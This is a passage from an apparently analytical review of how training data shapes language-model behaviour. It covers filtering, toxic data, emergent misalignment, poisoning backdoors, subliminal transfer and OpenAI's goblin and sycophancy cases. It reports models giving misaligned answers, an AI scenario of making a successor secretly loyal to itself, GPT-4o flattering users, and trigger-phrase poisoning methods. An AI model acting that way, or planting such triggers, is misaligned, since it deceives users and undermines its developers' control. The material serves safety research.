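| Unfiltered | 43% | 36% | 56.1% |
| Word list only | 35% | 24% | 55.5% |
| Word list and classifier | 35% | 26% | 57.4% |

Guessing would score about 25% on either biology test. In one version, the models did not see the answer options, and the researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than guessing in this version, but when they could see the options, they kept more than half of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance.

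O'Brien and colleagues checked whether easily guessed questions had distorted their test results. Many of the original questions were easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46%. They therefore left out 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly without seeing the question. The strict filter lowered the score by 24 points on the omitted questions and by about 8 on the rest, so the original test would have exaggerated the loss of knowledge.

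The filter might also have deleted examples of multiple-choice questions, leaving the model with less practice at the format. To test this, the researchers gave the unfiltered model and a filtered one extra training on nearly 100,000 such questions. Both improved by about 2 points, and the gap between them stayed the same.

The word list probably also removed many documents on other subjects. On a set of labelled documents, it caught 98% of those on the target subject, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on that subject. In ordinary web text, where the subject is rarer, that share was probably much lower. If 1% of the 410 million pretraining documents were on the target subject, the filter would have caught about 4.0 million of them. But it deleted about 34.5 million documents in all, so roughly 88% of the deleted documents would have been about something else. It would also have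 missed about 82,000 documents on the target subject, possibly enough to teach a model some of what the researchers wanted to keep from it.

Because the strict filter also removed so many harmless documents, its results alone can't show whether the model lost its knowledge from the removal of the hazardous documents or of the ordinary biology. The milder filter kept many of the harmless documents and still lowered the biology scores almost as much, so most of the effect probably came from documents that both filters removed. O'Brien and colleagues also describe replacing the documents deleted from midtraining with scientific text that had passed the classifier, which kept the share of science about the same.

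They released no model trained on data with random deletions. Such a control would be useful, but the general scores hardly changed, and losing text alone is unlikely to reduce scores in one subject to chance while leaving the others intact.

Even a successful filter removes only knowledge stored in the model. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models could use it well. A researcher who tested these models only with access to a search tool might therefore have concluded that the filter had no effect.

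The researchers also used fine-tuning to test whether the knowledge was missing or merely hidden. They trained the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens about the removed subject, and the models resisted relearning it better than any model protected by other means. A model whose makers had suppressed the knowledge after pretraining soon lost its protection, even when the researchers fine-tuned it on unrelated Wikipedia text.

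### Toxic text that helps after fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, but not for propensities such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. A model can be rude without any special information. They tested a smaller model that other researchers had trained without toxic and harmful text, and found it only slightly harder to turn harmful by fine-tuning and easier to turn harmful with a few bad examples in the prompt.

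Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and added toxic text. They trained models with about a billion parameters on mixtures of C4 and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few rules. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data, and each mixture was used to train two models with different seeds. The models then continued a set of prompts, and an automatic rater scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100.

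| Stage | No 4chan | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| After DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| With medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 |

Steering means pushing the outputs of certain attention heads away from toxicity while the model writes. Before any such treatment, the forum posts made the model more toxic by 8.1 points. After DPO, the model that had read them was less toxic by 11.4 points. In Yates's terms, the interaction between 4chan and DPO is

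27.5 − 49.5 − 38.9 + 41.4 = −19.5

This interaction is larger than either effect of the 4chan posts. A developer would remove the posts after testing only the pretrained models, but keep them after testing only the finished models.

Li and colleagues explain the reversal by arguing that a network given more toxic examples represents toxicity more distinctly from other things, so post-training can suppress it more precisely. As evidence, they report that simple classifiers trained on the outputs of individual attention heads recognised toxic text slightly better on average in the model with 25% 4chan data. Longpre and colleagues had already found that models trained on heavily filtered text generated less toxicity but were worse at recognising it.

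However, the models with more toxic text also had more training. Li and colleagues held the amount of C4 constant so that no harm could come from losing clean text, so the total grew from 20.1 billion tokens to 25.7 billion as they added 4chan posts. Extra training alone is a poor explanation, because the benefit stopped growing at 10% or 15% and then shrank, while the total kept rising. The forum style of the posts is harder to rule out, because the researchers did not train a model on the same quantity of polite forum conversation. The experiment shows that 4chan made these models easier to detoxify, and toxicity is the most plausible reason but not the only possible one.

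### Does reading about AI make a model misbehave?

The training data of language models contains a great deal about AI, including science fiction about machines that turn on their makers and research papers that warn of it. Some researchers worry that a model told it is an AI will then behave like the AI in these texts. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text without most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents in which AI systems faced difficult choices. The systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

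The test had 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what the AI's makers intended. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the designing AI's own goals. The researchers based some scenarios on articles and others on textbooks, and wrote artificial documents only for the article-based ones. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

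| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The filter lowered the share of misaligned choices by 14 and 18 points, but it is hard to know which of the removed text was responsible. The filter used one list of terms for AI in general and another for intelligent non-human characters portrayed negatively, and it flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents. It therefore removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI as well as negative discussion, and probably some text that had little to do with AI. Tice and colleagues replaced the removed text by repeating documents they had kept, so the filtered model was pretrained on about 453.5 billion distinct tokens instead of 500 billion. They did not report a model trained with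 randomly chosen text removed for comparison.

Failure to understand the questions probably does not fully explain the filtered model's result, because a model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time, and the filter moved the result away from 50%. But a model trained on little text about AI might treat an "AI assistant" as it would a human one. The improvement would then come from lacking a concept rather than from learning a more favourable view of AI.

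The comparison between the two kinds of artificial document is much better controlled. There were about 2,800 of each kind for every article question, in the same formats and about similar situations, and the main difference was what the AI in them chose to do. That difference changed the result by 42 points on the article questions. Training on thousands of documents per question is close to training on the test itself, but the gap was still 34 points on the textbook questions, for which the researchers had written no documents. Both sets of questions came from the same AI model and had the same two-option form, so the result may not apply to an AI carrying out long tasks.

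Adding documents about badly behaved AI had little effect, even though removing natural text about AI had a large one. The ordinary text may already contain so many descriptions of sinister AI that a few more make little difference. Adding the same documents to the filtered text would test this explanation. Tice and colleagues did combine the filter with the documents about well-behaved AI, and the result was about the same as with those documents alone, although the filter by itself had improved the result by 14 points.

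Post-training changed the order of the models, much as it had for Li and colleagues. After all four went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about well-behaved AI remained the best. When the prompt also included an instruction to behave well, it made misaligned choices 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Good examples therefore seem to help both before and after post-training. The timing of bad examples seems to matter. They did no lasting harm when spread throughout pretraining, but Tice and colleagues report that adding them only late in training could leave a model more misaligned even after post-training.

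All these figures come from one training run for each model. The published margins of error reflect eight ways of presenting the questions and do not measure variation between random seeds. Each run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or $40,000 at $2 an hour, which explains why the runs were not repeated. Chance is unlikely to account for a 42-point gap, but it could easily account for the 6-point gap between ordinary text and badly behaved AI.

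Changing only the data used at the end of training would take less compute. Tice and colleagues found that adding the good examples only in the last 1% of training, after midtraining, worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. After post-training, 15.2% of choices were misaligned when the examples were added late, compared with 13.2% when they were added throughout. Researchers could start several such runs from one saved model and repeat them with different data orders. However, these runs would measure the effect of text added late, and a filter applied from the beginning might work differently.

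### Do small models predict large ones?

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, measured how often data choices based on small models hold for larger ones. They trained models on 25 data recipes, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds each. Some recipes were ablations, such as one large collection with its code or Reddit posts removed.

When two recipes were compared using models with 150 million parameters, the better one was also better at 1 billion parameters, averaged over three seeds, about 80% of the time. The 25 recipes form 300 pairs, so the small models ranked about 240 pairs correctly, compared with 150 expected by chance. They needed only about 2% of the computing power. Eight methods that extrapolated from several sizes did no better with the same amount of computing power.

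The 80% is an average over ten tests, and the tests differ widely. Results from very small models can be used to predict full-size results on an easy science test, but not on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Small models fail nearly every problem on two programming tests, so their accuracy is almost useless for comparing data. When Magnusson and colleagues instead measured the probability that the small models gave to the correct answer, they could predict the better recipe at full size about 80% of the time on these tests. The same change did not help with mathematics.

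The 80% figure is probably too optimistic for an ablation. The 25 recipes include very different collections, and large differences are easier to predict than small ones. A recipe with 5% of its text removed is much closer to the original than most of the recipes are to one another. At 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 points for some recipes, which could hide the effect of a modest filter. Some recipes also seem to overtake others as models grow, which no one can predict from a ranking at a single small size.

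Longpre and colleagues trained models on web text collected up to different years and tested them on material from other years. For models with 1.5 billion parameters, each year of mismatch lowered performance by 0.41 points on average, with a correlation of 0.61. For models with 20 million parameters, the loss was 0.08 points and the correlation was 0.07, so an experiment using only small models would have missed the effect. Avicenna's rule that drugs should be tested on people and not on horses guards against the same danger.

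A small model may also lack the ability in question, in which case filtering its training data cannot remove that ability. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem by training their unfiltered model until it scored above 50% on the full set of biology questions.

No one has tested the alignment results this way. *DataDecide* covers knowledge, reasoning and code in models of up to 1 billion parameters, and it compares them before post-training. Post-training reversed the effect of toxic text and, in one model, the effect of text about badly behaved AI. Tice and colleagues cite earlier evidence that pretraining has more influence on larger models, but they leave open whether a fixed quantity of good examples would be enough for a much larger model.

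## Changing the fine-tuning data, its amount and its effect by layer, 2025 to 2026

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that researchers can run the controls and repeated seeds that most pretraining ablations lack. Many of these experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues, who reported it in 2025, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the user had not asked for and the answers did not mention. On questions unrelated to code, the model sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice.

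How often it did so depended on the questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) reports that the original rates were 20% of answers to eight questions Betley and colleagues had selected, and 6% of answers to 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

### Two controls for insecure code

Betley and colleagues also made two control datasets. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes them and tests them again. One pairs the same requests with secure answers. The other keeps the insecure answers, but the users ask for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Models trained on either control showed almost no broad misalignment.

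| | User makes an ordinary coding request | User asks for flawed code to teach with |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is insecure | misaligned | not misaligned |
| Answer is secure | not misaligned | no dataset |

The secure control rules out everything it shares with the insecure dataset, including fine-tuning itself and thousands of requests for code. The educational control seems to rule out the insecure code as a sufficient cause, because it contains the same code as the insecure dataset and only the requests differ. In Mackie's terms, the insecure code and the ordinary requests would each be a necessary part of a sufficient set. Betley and colleagues suggested that when a user asks for insecure code, the request explains the answer without implying that the assistant is malicious.

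The secure control has proved more reliable than the educational one. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational data with seven seeds and found almost no misalignment when they asked the usual questions. When they added a note about preparing materials for a class to the same questions, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the note. The educational requests had therefore made GPT-4.1's misalignment depend on prompts that resembled the training data, rather than preventing it. The note had little effect on GPT-4o, which gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time.

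Nadaf made the same comparison on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and did not find the expected order. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational version. A more sensitive measure, of how the first training step would shift the model's preference between a misaligned answer and an aligned one, did support the original account. The insecure data shifted the preference further towards the misaligned answer in 69% of 75 groups of prompts, but the difference was only about 7% of the shift that the two datasets had in common. A step on harmless chat also shifted the preference towards the misaligned answer. There is good evidence that insecure answers matter, but whether the user's stated purpose matters seems to depend on the model and on the wording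 of the test.

### The same effect from other data

Fine-tuning on bad advice can have the same effect as fine-tuning on bad code. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Each question had a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on the wrong answers in any one of the subjects, but not after fine-tuning on the correct ones. After training on bad advice about cars, it suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

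This comparison is close to Mill's joint method. The datasets that produce the effect differ in subject but all contain wrong answers, and the datasets that don't produce it contain none. The comparison rules out explanations that apply only to code, such as that a model associates insecure programs with hacking forums.

The wrong answers also all came from a language model that researchers had told to be wrong, so the fine-tuned model might have been copying that writer's hidden character. Wang and colleagues tested this by using reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini for its own inaccurate answers. Misalignment still appeared in many of the subjects, although a reward carries far less information about a writer than thousands of finished answers do.

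They also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned. This counts against the view in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that narrow fine-tuning mainly erodes earlier safety training. Erosion may contribute in models that have had safety training, but it can't be necessary for the effect.

Other researchers have extended the agreement to more models. According to Wang and colleagues, Edward Turner and colleagues found emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. In a 14-billion-parameter model, 40% of answers were misaligned while 99% stayed coherent. Turner's datasets contained bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up extreme sports. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers eight open models and thirteen datasets. The models' susceptibility varied widely and had no clear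 relation to their size. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment also misbehaved in different ways, so two cases listed as the same effect in a table of agreement may be different behaviours.

"Bad medical advice" combines a subject, medicine, with a task, giving advice. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated the two with a factorial design of three subjects and four tasks, including summarising. They misaligned a model on one of the twelve combinations and tested it on all of them. Misalignment spread easily from medicine to finance or sport but less easily from one task to another. A developer who tested a model misaligned by bad medical advice only on medical summaries might therefore miss most of the misalignment.

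Such well-controlled experiments can still be confounded. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Forty safe examples seemed to reverse the misalignment caused by the first round of risky advice, and the model stayed aligned even during the second. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid reversal largely disappeared and the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again.

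### How much bad data it takes

To apply the method of concomitant variation, researchers mix good and bad examples in different proportions. The table shows the results on standard questions, which had no special connection with the training data.

| Study | Bad data | Mixed with | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | subtly wrong health advice | correct advice | mild at 25% bad |
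| Wang and colleagues | insecure code | secure code | mild at 75% bad |
| Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* | wrong advice on finance, health or law | correct advice | noticeable only beyond 75% bad |
| Dubiński and colleagues | insecure code | ordinary chat | below 0.4% in GPT-4o, even at 90% bad |

These thresholds differ too much to establish what share of bad data is safe. The studies used different data and different graders. Ouyang and colleagues also contradict themselves about smaller shares, writing in one place that 10% to 25% bad data has insignificant effects and in another that it raises misaligned outputs tenfold.

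The result in the last row also depends heavily on how the researchers asked the questions. When Dubiński and colleagues told GPT-4o to format its answers as a Python string, which made the prompts look more like the coding tasks, 22.3% of answers were misaligned at a 20% share of insecure code and 25.0% at a 90% share. Depending on the prompts, the same models produce a curve that stays flat near zero or one that climbs early and then levels off. It therefore helps to vary the prompts as well as the dose, as Karimullah's version of Avicenna's rule about strength would suggest. Measuring inside the network can also reveal an effect at a lower dose. Wang and colleagues found that a feature associated with toxic characters became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero.

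The horizontal axis is also a problem because Wang and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples, so every bad example they added replaced a good one. The number of bad examples, their share and the number of good examples changed together, and any of the three could have produced the curve. Separating the number of bad examples from their share requires datasets of different sizes, as in this invented case.

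| Dataset | Bad examples | Good examples | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 5,400 | 10% |
| B | 1,500 | 4,500 | 25% |
| C | 1,500 | 13,500 | 10% |

If the share governs the effect, C should behave like A. If the count does, C should behave like B.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents in pretraining data that taught models to behave abnormally when a particular phrase appeared. A fixed number of documents worked about equally well on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. A graph of the effect against the share would have made larger models look easier to poison, because the same number of documents made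 up a smaller share of their larger datasets.

The poisoning experiments don't show that emergent misalignment depends on the number of bad examples rather than their share. Their clean text almost never contained the special phrase, so it taught the models nothing that conflicted with the planted documents. Correct health advice does conflict with wrong health advice, because it trains the model to answer the same sort of question differently. The share of bad examples may matter when the good examples conflict with them, and the number may matter when they don't. This would also explain the two curves from Dubiński and colleagues, since ordinary chat trains a model to answer ordinary questions but not questions that look like code.

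Good examples can greatly reduce misalignment, depending on when they are used in training. Wang and colleagues further trained a model that they had misaligned with 6,000 insecure programs, and about 120 secure programs were enough to bring misalignment down to 0.1%. Yet training on a mixture that was 25% secure code, or 1,500 examples, still left mild misalignment. The recovery may also be incomplete. After 10,000 examples of good chat, GPT-4o seemed aligned on standard questions, but Dubiński and colleagues still found misaligned answers ten times as often with the Python format, at a rate of only 0.41%.

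Bad examples differ in their effect, so counting them is not enough. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that removing 20% of the bad examples lowered the misalignment rate by 5 percentage points or raised it by 10, depending on which ones were removed. Variety also matters. When Nadaf spread a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects, it produced more misalignment than would be expected from concentrating it in a single subject.

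The number of training steps is another possible unit. In the poisoning experiments, packing planted documents densely into fewer batches made each document less effective, and Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour. Steps are also an imperfect measure, because the model learns more from some than from others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules and found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. How well a model has learned the bad data may therefore predict its misalignment better than how long it has trained.

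### A trait that leaves no visible trace

Measuring the dose is harder still when nobody can see the ingredient. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass a trait to another model through data that has no apparent connection with it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

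1. Tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of random numbers.
2. Delete every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the numbers that remain.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student names cats more often than before, although it was fine-tuned only on numbers. Askin and colleagues note that misalignment can also pass to a student through numbers, code or written reasoning from a misaligned teacher.

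Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the shared starting point, and a little algebra shows why it matters. Let Δ be the small parameter change that gave the teacher its trait, and let *J* be a table of how much each output changes with each parameter.

1. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the original model's by about *J*Δ.
2. The student starts as the original model and trains to match the teacher. If its loss is the squared difference in outputs, its first step goes in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ.
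3. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is Δ · *J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|², which is never negative.

So imitating the teacher on any subject moves the student in the teacher's direction, or at worst perpendicular to it. The argument doesn't determine how far the student moves or which traits it picks up. It also fails if the student and teacher start from different parameters, because the gap between their outputs is then no longer *J*Δ.

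Experiments support a weaker version of this claim. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of three animal preferences between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer between small Pythia models that differed in their initial parameters, the order of their pretraining data, or both. They compared each student with controls trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

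| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The gain is the rise in the probability of naming the animal. The medians overstate the typical effect, especially in the lower rows, because they leave out every student that failed to beat the controls. A shared starting model makes the effect much stronger, but the effect can occur without one.

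Subliminal learning also depends on the training method. Many of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. The rank of the correction limits how complicated it can be. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights, but Tang and colleagues found transfer in a Pythia model with all the weights trained. The prompt also matters. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the prompt began with the same standard introduction as in training, and in 12.9% without it.

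The numbers carry a statistical trace of the trait that a reader would not notice. Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased teacher wrote each number, then drew new numbers at random with the same frequencies. These lists preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Other researchers found that much of the effect depends on a few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), excluding those positions from training mostly removes the effect.

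Filtering by content can therefore lead to a false conclusion about the cause. Suppose developers find that a model prefers owls and suspect a dataset of numbers written by an older model. They find no mention of owls in it and conclude that the preference came from pretraining. Or they delete every sentence about birds from a larger dataset and retrain, and the preference survives. This shows that the sentences about birds were not necessary for the preference, but the rest of the data could still have caused it. Askin and colleagues cite a similar case from a commercial training pipeline, where filtering out episodes of cheating did not remove the misalignment that followed.

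The proper control is the same kind of data from a copy of the teacher that lacks the trait. This comparison treats the model that generated the data as the training component, whatever the data is about. The same dataset may change a student related to the teacher but have no noticeable effect on another student. A dataset that passes a test on one model may therefore be unsafe for a different one.

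Askin and colleagues had a student model write its own answers to harmless prompts while a misaligned teacher supplied only the probability of each token. The student still became misaligned, more so than when it trained on text the teacher had written. Filtering the teacher's writing could not have prevented this, because the teacher wrote none of the answers. They then kept the same teacher and changed the prompts and texts. The choice of data affected how much misalignment passed to the student, while the teacher determined which subjects and tasks the misalignment affected most.

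### Undoing the update, or blocking part of it

Instead of changing the data, researchers can change what the model learned from it. LoRA makes this convenient because it stores the correction separately. If *W*₀ is a table of original weights, the fine-tuned weights are

*W* = *W*₀ + *s* × (α/*r*)*BA*

where *B* and *A* are two thin tables that training fills in, *r* is the rank and α is a constant. The factor *s* is normally 1. Setting it to 0 restores the original model, 0.5 applies half the correction, and 2 exaggerates it.

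Varying *s* gives a dose curve without seed variance, since every point uses the same correction from the same run. Only the size of the learned change varies, so the curve shows whether the behaviour grows with it. But halving the correction differs from halving the training. Suppose training moves a weight from 0 towards 10 and closes half the remaining gap on each pass. After two passes the weight is 7.5, and half of that correction is 3.75, whereas a single pass would have given 5. Scaling also can't separate the effects of individual training examples, because they are mixed together in *B* and *A*.

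Giving each layer its own *s* shows where in the network the correction matters. *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) describes a repair that resets a small set of weights, in a chosen layer and those before it, until the model again represents harmful requests much as it did before fine-tuning. A successful repair shows that resetting those weights is enough to fix the problem. As with the edits Hase and colleagues studied, it doesn't show that the problem was located only there.

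Nief and colleagues made a more informative comparison by testing one part of the correction and then the rest. They first switched the correction on only in the feed-forward blocks of the first half of the layers, and only at the word "Qwen" in the model's standard introduction. This was sufficient to recover the preference for the animal. When they switched on only the rest of the correction, the preference disappeared. The researchers caution that pieces of the rest might interfere with one another, so a smaller piece of it might still have a strong effect.

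A third technique acts during fine-tuning. Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced it in 2025 as concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes a chosen concept from the network's state while the model learns. If *h* is the state and *v* is a direction of length 1 that represents the concept, the network continues with

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

Removing the component along the direction (1, 0) from the state (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). Strengthening the concept at that point can no longer reduce the loss, so training does not push the model to do so. Because the data stays the same, the ablation tests whether the data's effect on behaviour passes through the concept.

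Nadaf applied the same kind of projection to a set of directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the reckless directions to a model without the bad fine-tuning raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. But the projection also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in its training data, so the broad misalignment may have disappeared only because the fine-tuning no longer worked.

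In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) identified 20 features in the middle of a Llama model that could both cause misalignment and reverse it. They then added a penalty to the training loss whenever fine-tuning pushed those features in the harmful direction. A moderate penalty cut misalignment from 40% to 21%, while the model still gave about as much wrong financial advice as it did when fine-tuned without the penalty. A much stronger penalty cut misalignment to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers became incoherent. Freezing all the later layers largely prevented this incoherence. Penalising random features reduced misalignment much less.

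With more passes over the data, the misalignment gradually came back. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu restored the original model's state at the layer where they had applied the penalty, the misalignment disappeared, so the signal was reaching that layer by some other route. They then found new features there that could control the misalignment. As with Mackie's two criminals, the 20 features produced the misalignment in a short run, but others could replace them.

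Several studies trace such features to characters in the pretraining data. Wang and colleagues found that the feature that most strongly controls misalignment in GPT-4o responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that other features weaken during fine-tuning on bad data, and that strengthening some of them again can restore good behaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the likely source of the harmful features in four open models and found stories about villains and domination. If those stories are a necessary part of the cause, a model pretrained without them should be harder to misalign with insecure code. Testing this would require four models, one for each combination of pretraining with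 or without the stories and fine-tuning on secure or insecure code.

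## Tracing a behaviour through a laboratory's training stages, 2025 to 2026

Researchers who run fine-tuning experiments choose the suspect dataset in advance, but developers of a commercial model usually start with an unwanted behaviour and a long series of training stages that might have produced it. OpenAI's April 2026 account of ChatGPT's goblins describes a search for the cause of one such behaviour in unusual detail.

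### How OpenAI traced the goblins

In November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. Both had become more common since the launch, "gremlin" by 52%. But a new release changes many things at once, so the timing alone could not identify the cause. OpenAI adds that the habit may have started before the launch.

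GPT-5.4 brought a larger rise, and this time OpenAI looked at where the goblins appeared. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the mentions, which leaves 97.5% of responses and 33.3% of mentions for everything else. The ratio of the two rates is

(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) = 26.7 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 78

This is close to Mill's method of agreement. But users chose the personality themselves, and people who want a nerdy assistant may ask more questions about fantasy games. The Nerdy personality was also an instruction to be playful and to "undercut pretension". A model that had never been rewarded for mentioning goblins might still mention them more often when told to write like that. The factor of 78 therefore mixes the effects of the users' choice, the instruction and the training. Giving the model the same questions with and without the instruction would remove the effect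 of the users' choice, but would not separate the effect of the instruction from that of the training.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with creature words and some without. The Nerdy reward tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that produces this percentage is 21, with 16 favouring creatures. If creature words had no effect on the reward and the datasets were independent, 16 or more out of 21 would favour creatures only about once in 75 times, so the effect is probably real.

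The audit resembles the method of difference because each comparison holds the task constant. But two answers to the same task differ in more than one word. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and OpenAI had designed the reward to encourage playfulness, so the mention of a goblin may not have raised the score by itself. One could test this by replacing "goblin" with "bug" in an otherwise identical answer and scoring it again.

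Reinforcement learning would spread the word either way, because it makes the whole answer more likely, but the difference affects how to fix the problem. If the reward favoured a tone, the model could still pick up other words after two were removed from the training data. OpenAI did find others when it searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, including "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon". A reward that favoured creatures in general would explain these words equally well.

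None of this explained why the model mentioned goblins when the Nerdy personality was off. OpenAI tracked the rate of mentions over the course of training with and without the Nerdy prompt, a use of concomitant variation, and found that both rates grew by nearly the same proportion. It concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to responses without the prompt.

One would expect equal growth if training had changed something that all the answers share. If the logit for "goblin" rises by 1.39 everywhere, the rare word's probability roughly quadruples, so a rate of 0.5% becomes 2% and a rate of 0.005% becomes 0.02%. But another reward, or a batch of text unrelated to the Nerdy personality, could also have raised both rates fourfold. Ruling that out would require comparing two models that differ only in the Nerdy reward, a comparison OpenAI doesn't report.

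Cost is only a partial excuse, because the Nerdy reward belongs to post-training and the repeat could have started from a saved model.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. This drop isn't evidence of the reward's effect either. If former Nerdy users simply began to get goblins at everyone else's rate, mentions would have fallen by about 66% without any change to the model's parameters.

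GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it was not an ablation of the reward that OpenAI blamed for the goblins. OpenAI had removed the personality from the product, and GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone identified the reward. The data for its supervised fine-tuning also contained many creature words. Goblins were more common in GPT-5.5 than in GPT-5.4, even with Nerdy answers left out, but this does not show that OpenAI had blamed the wrong thing.

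For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data at the same time. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it also added an instruction not to mention creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so anyone can run the same model with and without it. This comparison is a clean use of the method of difference, but it tests the instruction and not the training.

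### Several changes in one update

A year earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because the model had begun to flatter its users. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began reversing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The previous version was more balanced, so something in the update caused the change.

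In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI first attributed the model's flattery to one cause, too much attention to short-term feedback. A few days later, it explained that the update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have weakened its main reward, which had been limiting the flattery.

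In a hypothetical example, the main reward scores a candid answer 1.0 points higher than a flattering one, and each of two new rewards scores the flattering answer 0.6 points higher.

| Rewards in use | Lead of the candid answer |
|---|---|
| main only | 1.0 |
| main and first new reward | 0.4 |
| main and second new reward | 0.4 |
| all three | −0.2 |

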